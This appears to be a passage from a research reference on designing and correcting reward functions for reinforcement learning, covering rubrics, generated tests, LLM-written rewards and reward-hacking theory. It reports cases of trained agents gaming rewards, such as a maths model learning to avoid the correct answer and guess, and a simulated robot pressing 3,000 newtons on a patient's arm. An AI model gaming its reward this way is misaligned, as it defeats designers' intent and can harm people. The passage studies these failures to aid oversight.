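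Partial credit helps GRPO because it makes ties less common. If each answer passes with probability p, a group of eight gets identical pass/fail rewards with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% at p = 0.1. Bansal, Amer and colleagues measured this while training a small model to rewrite search queries (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, 2026). Their graded reward separated the answers in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass/fail reward. They report that all eight rewrites failed in 18% of groups under the pass/fail reward. If the 6.5% and 18% describe the same runs, all eight succeeded in about 75% of groups. Much of the extra signal may then have come from ranking rewrites that already worked, whereas the progress signal in KeyCorridor went to an agent that had not yet succeeded at all.

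### Do experts write better rubrics?

Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, on rubrics from different sources. They used about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. They then tested the trained models on 1,000 other HealthBench questions, using the physicians' criteria.

| Source of the training reward | Test score |
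|---|---|
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Rubrics from a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubrics from a model alone | 32.0% |
| No rubric, judge compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |

The physicians' rubrics beat the model's unaided ones by 2.8 percentage points, but the model's rubrics did better than the physicians' when it was given a reference answer. Experts can therefore contribute by supplying a good answer instead of a list of criteria. These results support a weaker claim than Gunjal and colleagues' statement that expert guidance is crucial. In a separate comparison, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, 0.6 points below the physicians' figure. Differences of about a point may be due to chance, since what appears to be the same setup as the 35.9% row scored 37.2% in another of their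 experiments.

Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the result from the 37.2% achieved with complete rubrics to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Removing the criteria about pitfalls made no difference, possibly because the model wrote poor ones. Gunjal and colleagues note that writing a good pitfall criterion requires anticipating the likely mistakes. GPT-4o's reward machines had a similar weakness when they covered the steps towards a goal but not the ways to lose progress.

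The gap is far larger when researchers test judging instead of training. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers covering chat, code, science, instruction following and safety. For each pair, two annotators wrote criteria from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into one rubric. Seven language models then chose the better answer, using either their own rubrics or the human ones. They agreed with the human preference in 47% to 60% of cases with their own rubrics and in 73% to 85% with the human ones, where guessing would give 50%. Each model gained between 22 and 28 points from the human rubrics.

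One instruction was to write Java code that converts SQL database queries to another format "to handle all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human rubric required an answer to say so and to define what it would cover. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and treated "all the cases" as a requirement. It therefore favoured an incomplete converter presented as complete over an honest answer with a limited scope. Across five ways of generating rubrics, the models recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. More than half of the criteria they wrote matched no human criterion, although some could still be reasonable.

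Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. A single missing criterion can decide such a pair, whereas training averages over thousands of questions, many of which don't have this difficulty. This probably explains part of why the gap was about 26 points on these pairs but 3 points in training. Asking the models to revise their rubrics didn't close the larger gap. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy went from 58.0% to 58.6% after one round of revision and to 58.2% after two.

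*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate automatic method. A model drafts five rubrics, and the system keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria and removes any that the weak model passes noticeably more often than the strong one. The biggest improvement came from an automated search for missing events. One model writes deliberately poor answers that the rubric might miss, a second lists their defects without seeing the rubric, and the system adds criteria for the defects that the rubric does not cover.

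Even so, on four benchmarks that included law, finance and health, rankings of eight models' answers based on the finished rubrics were only moderately similar to those based on the experts' rubrics. The average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Very roughly, the two sets of rubrics would put a pair of answers in the same order about two times in three. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics.

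Such a review can be fairly cheap. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 draft rubrics for 7,034 medical questions. One physician flagged wrong, unclear or missing criteria in each draft, and a second checked the changes. They agreed after one round for 75% of the rubrics, and none took more than three. The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about five and a half minutes and $2.16 per rubric. Training a small model on the finished rubrics raised its score on the hard part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%. This compares the model before and after training, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the physicians' edits.

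Lyu and colleagues then condensed recurring patterns in the rubrics into 119 principles, which physicians refined. GPT-5.1 used them to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions without a physician reviewing each one. As with the fuller prompt for grid tasks, people corrected the instructions once instead of every draft. The experts in Bansal and colleagues' study did even less, grading about 100 query rewrites and explaining their grades. The researchers turned those explanations into one rubric for all queries. The trained model's search results were up to about 6% better than those of models trained on sparse rewards, but the study didn't test a model-written rubric for comparison, so this doesn't show how much the experts contributed.

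### How often are the tests wrong?

A test suite can make two kinds of error, passing a wrong program or failing a correct one. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) added problems whose tests made each kind of error to a model's training data. Either kind could make the model stop improving early or make training collapse. Language models did not write all of these tests, but the same errors occur in the tests they do write.

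*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes several generated test suites. For one problem, the tests caught many wrong programs that had previously passed, while almost every program known to be correct still passed. For another, they caught a wrong program but used inputs so large that most of the correct programs ran out of time. Two more suites included inputs that the problem statement had ruled out, so correct programs failed.

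The researchers remove the worst generated tests first and check how many known-correct programs still pass. If they would have to remove a large part of the suite, either many of the tests are wrong or the tests have exposed a bug that many supposedly correct programs share. Somebody then has to go back to the problem statement to find out which.

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) addresses wrong programs that pass their tests. A language model writes the tests, and the system discards invalid ones. It then runs the remaining tests on a collection of faulty programs and groups the tests by which programs they reject. Keeping tests from different groups can cover more kinds of mistake than just keeping more tests.

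These studies give examples and repairs but no overall error rate for model-written tests. The closest figure comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which examined programs that earned a reward during training but that a separate measure counted as false passes. The test suites were not necessarily model-written. Under rules settled by human reviewers, 48% of those programs were verifiably wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%), so a flagged pass isn't always a real error. An audit that took few resources before training also predicted quite well which tasks would produce the most false passes (rank correlation 0.80), so people could check those tasks first.

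### Searching for a reward in mathematics

The closest counterpart to Eureka is a search by Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. Kimi K2, a large language model, wrote ten reward functions in each of five rounds. The researchers used each function to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for 500 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They ranked the functions by the model's results on 1,319 test questions and gave Kimi K2 the ranking before the next round. The search took about 40 hours on one graphics card.

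The researchers added each generated function to three fixed rewards, two for the answer's format and one for its correctness. The correctness reward was 3 for an exact match, 0.9 for an answer within 10%, 0.5 for one within 20%, and −1.5 for anything further off. They ranked the functions by an F1 score, which under their definitions equals 2a / (1 + a), where a is accuracy. Ranking by accuracy gives the same order, so the table shows accuracy.

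| Added to the three fixed rewards | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.8% |
| Best single function: up to 3 points for three or more lines of reasoning | 64.9% |
| Five good functions, one from each round | 66.0% |
| Five functions drawn at random | 2.4% |
| Bonus for correct answers, largest for 30 words of reasoning or fewer | 3.0% |
| Penalty if the correct answer appears in the reasoning | 5.5% |
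| Bonus for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters | 9.4% |

Most functions made little difference. The average F1 score rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the fifth, compared with 0.609 for the fixed rewards alone. Only about six of the 50 functions led to an accuracy above 60%. As on DoorKey-8×8, much of the benefit came from having a way to identify the few good drafts.

The random draw is a poor test of that selection because it happened to include the bonus for short reasoning, which was ruinous by itself. About 72% of random draws of five would include none of the three ruinous functions. The draw's collapse is therefore weak evidence for Ahmadi and colleagues' claim that their ranked feedback causes the improvement. It does show that one bad term can spoil a sum that includes good ones.

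The penalty for writing the answer interacted badly with the reward for getting it right, though both looked sensible. The penalty was meant to stop the model from copying the answer into its reasoning, and gave −1 if the correct number appeared there and +1 otherwise. A correct answer with its working written out therefore scored 3 − 1 = 2, while an answer that was up to 10% off and never mentioned the correct number scored 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. This reduced the advantage of being right from 2.1 to 0.1. The highest reward, 4, went to a correct answer that never appeared in the working, and the model learned to avoid the number and guess. A person reading the function could probably have foreseen this.

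Ahmadi and colleagues blame all three failures on strong penalties that ignore correctness, but the bonus for short reasoning went only to correct answers. The model instead learned to write almost no reasoning before it had learned to solve the problems, and then gave arbitrary numbers.

The best function looks easy to exploit, since a model could fill its reasoning with pointless lines. The researchers checked for this and found that correct answers averaged 6.5 lines and contained more arithmetic than wrong ones, which averaged 5.5 lines. This is evidence against simple padding, but not against subtler forms of reward hacking.

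It is harder to say how much the model's mathematics improved. The researchers chose functions using the same questions that gave the final scores, which probably inflates those scores a little. They also counted an answer as wrong if it wasn't in the required tags. When they accepted answers in other formats, the score for a combination of three functions rose from 58.5% to 67.7%, level with the best combination of five. They don't give the equivalent figure for the fixed rewards alone, so some of the 22-point gain may come from better formatting.

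### Why can a faulty reward go unnoticed?

GSM8K has an answer key, which exposed the three ruinous functions after a short training run. Simulated robots usually have a success metric that can expose such functions too. Medical answers and legal advice often have neither, so the trained model is tested with another rubric and another judge. A model trained on the faulty rubric for the SQL converter would have learned to claim that its code handled everything. Its reward would have risen, and so would its test score if the test used the same rubric.

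The studies of medical rubrics avoid part of this problem because physicians wrote separate criteria for the test. But in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini gave both the training rewards and the test scores, so a model that learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini overrates would have scored too high. Tkachenko and colleagues' training experiment compared two automatic ways of writing rubrics. As a check, they had two other models score the same final answers, and their method still did better.

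Mistakes by the judge may do less harm than expected. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models with a range of judges on medical, legal and financial questions. Because no perfect judge exists, they measured how often each judge agreed with three stronger models. Two people also checked 50 of one reference model's decisions and found no errors, though its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Judges that agreed more with the references didn't always train better models. Training with an inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, produced a score of 0.45 on HealthBench, nearly the same as the 0.46 with the much more expensive Grok 4.20. But training with a very weak judge left the smallest model well below its original score.

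This result concerns how well a judge applies criteria that came from experts. It gives no reason to think that training is equally robust to a bad rubric. A judge that makes scattered mistakes may still reward the better answer more often than not, but even a perfect judge can't reward an answer for meeting a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

To find such an omission, someone has to compare the rubric with judgements made without it. Bansal and colleagues did this before training by checking that their rubric ranked query rewrites in the same order as experts' grades. But experts don't always agree. When three physicians in Lyu and colleagues' study each chose the better of two answers, they were unanimous in only 55% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

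## Does correcting the reward give control over behaviour?

Correcting generated rewards has clearly changed what agents do, but control requires more than a change in behaviour. A person controls a trained agent through its reward if an edit changes the behaviour as they intended, without introducing other behaviour they would reject, and if this still holds in situations they haven't tested.

An advantage of written rewards is that people can correct them before any agent trains. They can read the code or the reward machine, find the faulty stage, change it, and check the change by adding up the rewards around a loop. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe reward machines as more structured and easier to verify than ordinary reward functions. They acknowledge that ARM-FM relies on a human check, but add that this "may be viewed as a feature", because it lets people interpret and refine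 what the agent will learn.

Edits to written rewards can also be narrow. In Meta-World, a person changed the sizes of some rewards but not the events that triggered them, so anyone with both versions could see exactly what differed. People have also got the behaviour they asked for, as when one sentence about the Ant's torso was enough to turn the robot the right way up. It is harder to tell how a correction affects behaviour that nobody asked about.

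### What prompts a correction?

All three corrections in ARM-FM's log concern learning or finishing the task. One reward machine did not account for a dropped key, one gave too few rewards along the way, and one left the robot arm stuck. None of the corrections was for an agent that finished the task in a way somebody disliked.

A person usually looks for a fault in the reward because training has gone badly. That makes some faults much easier to notice than others:

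| | The agent fails to learn the task | The agent learns the task |
|---|---|---|
| The reward matches what the designer wants | Somebody investigates and corrects the reward, as in KeyCorridor | Nobody needs to correct anything |
| The reward leaves out something the designer wants | Somebody investigates, but may repair only the learning problem | Nobody corrects anything unless they look closely at the behaviour |

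The two cells on the right look the same in a log of corrections. Suppose all seven rows of ARM-FM's log had a hidden fault, and a person had a one in ten chance of noticing each. The log would still have a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of recording none of them. The one in ten figure is invented, but the example shows why a log with few corrections is weak evidence that a reward matches its designer's intent.

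Hidden faults are probably rare in ARM-FM's grid worlds. An agent with six actions can't open a door too roughly, and people want little from it beyond reaching the goal. A robot arm has many more ways to do a task badly. The Meta-World reward machine gives reward only for reaching each stage, so an arm that slammed the object down could still collect the full reward.

People correct behaviour they dislike when asked to watch for it. In Eureka, a person remarked that the humanoid looked like it was doing a squat jump, although it was already moving forward. ROSETTA's annotators complained about speed. The number of corrections therefore depends partly on what people were looking for.

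### What happened when nobody asked for safety?

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended Eureka to physical robots. In one task, a small four-legged robot had to run forward at 2 metres per second. GPT-4 wrote one reward from a description that gave only the target speed and direction. It wrote a second from a description which added that the policy would run on a real robot and should keep it steady, with its torso level and about 0.34 metres off the ground, its leg movements smooth, and its joints within their limits.

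| Description given to GPT-4 | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 1.83 m/s | 0.0 m/s |
| Speed and safety | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

In simulation, the reward written without the safety request scored slightly better, but with that reward the real robot didn't move forward at all. The success metric measured only how close the robot came to the target speed, so there was no reason in the scores to correct the reward.

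When the description left out smoothness, GPT-4 still wrote a reward function that penalised abrupt changes of action and rotation of the body. But the function subtracted these penalties from the reward for speed, so a robot could make up for rough movement by running fast, and it had no terms for torso height or joint limits. The reward from the longer description multiplies five terms, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness, each with a maximum of 1. A torso 10 centimetres too low cuts the whole reward by about 39%, and a joint outside its limits cuts it to zero for that step, however fast the robot is running.

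Ma and colleagues explain why an automated search may leave out safety terms. A robot can often score higher in simulation by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search that ranks rewards by score will favour rewards that allow this behaviour. They also argue against adding safety terms after the search. A person would have to define each term by hand, and a penalty that outweighed the rest of the reward could make the robot too cautious to do the task. They expected the model to balance the terms better if it were given all of them from the start.

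The comparison appears to rest on one final reward function per description. Drafts from the same prompt can differ a lot, so the safety request may not account for the whole gap. The request also took some expertise, since somebody had to know the right torso height. For a later task, in which the robot balanced on a yoga ball, the prompt even included a suggested scale of 0.00001 for any penalty on motor torque.

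The safer reward didn't guarantee safe behaviour either. Ma and colleagues varied the simulator's physics during training, including friction and the robot's mass, to prepare the robot for real surfaces. GPT-4 chose how widely each should vary. When it was first given the ranges of values that an already trained robot could cope with, the 16 resulting policies averaged 1.66 m/s on the real robot. When it chose without those ranges, 15 of 16 policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way, and many immediately tripped the motors' protective cut-off. All of these policies had trained on the same reward function, so a person who had read and approved it could not have told from it which policies were dangerous.

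### Do newer models avoid the problem?

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides more recent evidence. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained agents and rated how fully each agent had done its task. For 214 clips, they also rated whether it had done the task in a natural way. Of the 75 clips rated high for completion, 11 (15%) were rated low for naturalness.

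In the most worrying clip, a robot scratches an itch on a simulated patient's arm. It earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward for the task, even though at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's reward includes terms for contact force, but including them was not enough to prevent this.

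The benchmark's reward was also at fault in two tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl. Of 67 clips, nine earned more than 75% of that reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained agents. Several of the search methods used this same reward to choose among drafts, so correcting only the generated functions would not have been enough.

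The study is small, and both raters are among its authors. The raters agreed closely on whether an agent had completed its task (a rank correlation of 0.83) but less on whether it looked natural (0.54). An odd gait in a simulator is also harmless. It matters more that high scores did not reveal the force on the patient's arm.

### How well do people judge a reward?

Even a person who looks for the right faults may miss them. Booth and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that experts overfit reward functions to the algorithm they use for testing, so the rewards work less well with other algorithms or settings. Trial and error naturally leads to this, because the designer keeps changing the reward until the agent succeeds, and some of those changes compensate for quirks of the algorithm. The Meta-World correction could have this weakness. Creus Castanyer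 and colleagues trained those agents with the soft actor-critic algorithm, and the values that got the robot arm moving may not work with another algorithm.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to judge the reward for each action in each state separately, whereas training maximises the total reward. This makes reward flooding easy to miss, because each small reward looks reasonable by itself.

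The survey figures quoted at the start of this reference come from the same work. The survey covered only 24 expert practitioners, so the 92% who had used trial and error were 22 people. No whole number of people out of 24 gives the 89% who rated their rewards as suboptimal, so some apparently didn't answer that question.

Published work has similar problems. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on training self-driving agents. Only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an attempt. Without the discount factor, a reader can't work out whether a repeated reward is large enough to cause flooding. For eight publications, the researchers explained how they had designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably.

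The researchers also developed eight simple checks for reward functions and applied them to published driving rewards, where they found flaws they describe as prevalent. Some faults in a driving reward can be found with arithmetic alone. Suppose a function gives 1 point per metre and takes away 1,000 for a crash. If staying parked scores zero, and ignoring discounting, an agent gains by driving as long as it crashes less than once per kilometre. Few people would knowingly accept that trade, but it is easy to overlook in a list of weights.

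*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between generated rewards and the benchmark's own, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping. Across tasks, this distance had almost no correlation with the trained agents' scores (−0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo). Further rounds of revision generally didn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's. A reviewer therefore can't reject a draft just because it differs from an expert's reward.

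### Can a tool compare a reward with a person's preferences?

People may find it easier to judge behaviour than code. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* builds on this with the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of sampled behaviours matches a person's. A simple score of this kind, ignoring ties, is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

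For example, suppose an expert compares 148 pairs of landings in Lunar Lander, and a reward function ranks 120 of them the same way. Its score is (120 − 28) / 148, or about 0.62. Computing this score doesn't require training an agent on the reward, because the clips already exist.

Eleven people tried the coefficient while choosing among reward functions for a small task about managing an agent's hunger and thirst. In this study, 55% of participants did no better than chance when they could see only the reward functions. With the coefficient, participants' success at picking a reward that trained a good agent rose by 41%. Their ratings of mental workload fell by a factor of 1.5, and 82% preferred having the coefficient.

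*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* studied people who tuned reward weights themselves. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when trained on rewards tuned with the coefficient, compared with 20% when trained on rewards tuned without it. The researchers report the difference as statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points.

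They also assumed that the available features could express what the designer wanted. When a feature is missing, the coefficient can still reveal a problem, because no weights will make the reward match the person's judgements. But this works only if the clips differ in the missing feature and the person can see the difference. A video of the robot scratching an arm, for example, doesn't show how hard it is pressing.

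### When can an agent exploit a written reward?

Theory helps explain why small errors in a reward are hard to rule out. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a written reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the written reward while lowering the true reward, which is what the designer wants the agent to maximise. They prove that if the agent can choose any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a written reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

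The reason is geometric. A policy's expected total reward is

Σ d(s, a) R(s, a),

where d(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in which changing the d values increases the total. If the written and true rewards point in different directions, some small change to the policy moves forward along one and backward along the other.

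Suppose a designer wants speed minus force, but the written reward counts only speed. A policy that gains 1 unit of speed and adds 2 of force raises the written reward by 1 and lowers the true one by 1. If someone corrects the written reward by subtracting half the force, that policy no longer gains anything. But a policy that gains 1 unit of speed and adds 1.5 of force still raises the corrected reward by 0.25 while lowering the true one by 0.5. The correction reduces the gain from exploiting the reward, but only a weight of exactly 1 on force removes it completely.

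Potential-based shaping passes this test only relative to the reward it started from. If that reward does not account for force, the shaped reward won't either, and neither will a reward machine that preserves the same best policy.

The theorem doesn't cover a choice among a limited set of policies, such as six trained agents. In such a set, a simplified reward might never rank a worse agent above a better one. This matters for the alignment coefficient because a reward can agree with a person on every sampled pair and still be hackable by a policy outside the sample. The theorem also concerns only what is possible, so a bad policy with a higher reward may exist without training ever finding it.

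Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an agent whose reward depends on only some of the attributes of the world that a person values. Limited resources force trade-offs between these attributes. They give conditions under which optimising any such incomplete reward indefinitely makes the outcome arbitrarily bad for the person.

For example, a robot might divide 10 units of effort between speed and gentleness. The person's satisfaction is the square root of the effort spent on speed plus the square root of the effort spent on gentleness, but the reward counts only speed.

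| Effort on speed | Effort on gentleness | Person's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.2 |

At first, training makes the person better off, because the robot was too slow. After the halfway point, each gain in speed is worth less to the person than the gentleness lost. The decline stops at 3.2 here only because effort can't fall below zero. In the full model, an omitted attribute may have no lower limit.

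### Can an agent allow for mistakes in its reward?

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The method assumes that the designer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. The agent infers which true objectives are consistent with that choice and plans cautiously where they differ.

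Suppose a designer trains a robot on grass and dirt, with a reward function that doesn't mention lava. The robot later reaches a map where crossing lava would reduce its travel penalty by 0.5. Read literally, the function adds no penalty for lava, but the designer would have written the same function whether or not they minded lava, because there was none in training. The function is therefore no evidence either way, and the robot should keep its initial estimate of the penalty for lava. If that estimate gives a 50% chance of a penalty of 10, the expected penalty is 5, which is more than the 0.5 saved, so the robot should go around.

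Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the approach can reduce side effects and reward hacking. It suits cases where something omitted from the reward first matters in a new environment, but it could do harm when the designer overlooked something that was present all along. For example, if agents in training pressed with varying force and the reward ignored force, the approach would treat the omission as evidence that force doesn't matter.

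### How much do the theoretical problems matter in practice?

One reply is that training is limited, and in the example above, an agent that stopped at 5 units of speed would leave the person better off than before. Stopping training early would also have helped the agents that Zhang and colleagues trained directly on their progress function. But only a separate measure of success could show when to stop, because the written reward was still going up.

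Independent tests can provide that measure. A separate score based on human preferences revealed the problem with the robot that hurt the patient's arm, and running the four-legged robot outside the simulator revealed the problem with the reward written without a safety request. A program can also look for tests that reveal flaws. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that chooses the next environment in which a designer should examine a reward. In simulated driving, it led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or picking those that looked hardest. One useful test was a road with only two other cars, which looked easy but made the car crash. The experiment simulated the designers from a known true reward, so it doesn't show how well people would use the tests.

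A test also has to measure the right thing. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of completion correlated well with the benchmark score on Meta-World (0.78) but poorly on the tasks with patients (0.36), where success depended on contact that was hard to see. Claude Opus 5, judging the same kind of video, was least accurate on the agents with the highest scores, where its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. The model had also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, until a person noticed and had the clips rendered again. For a robot that touches people, a force sensor would be a better test than video ratings from people or a model.

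Another reply is that people can keep correcting the reward after deployment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating an incomplete reward over time can lead to better outcomes in their model. In the example with 10 units of effort, a person who noticed the loss of gentleness at 6 units of speed could add gentleness to the reward before the agent did much harm. This depends on checking often enough and on being able to undo what the agent has already done, and correcting the reward code does not undo an injury.

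Continued correction also matters because the world changes. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) points out that reward design assumes the environment is stable and matches the real one, or that designers can adjust it without changing what the reward means. A driving reward that people corrected on quiet roads may need another correction when traffic patterns change, even if the first correction was right.

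Some ways of controlling behaviour don't involve the reward. A person held Ma and colleagues' robot on a leash in case it fell while balancing on its ball in the laboratory, and the researchers limited its speed outdoors. The motor cut-off also stopped jerky policies that had trained on a carefully written reward. These safeguards worked without anyone having to find out what was wrong with the reward first.
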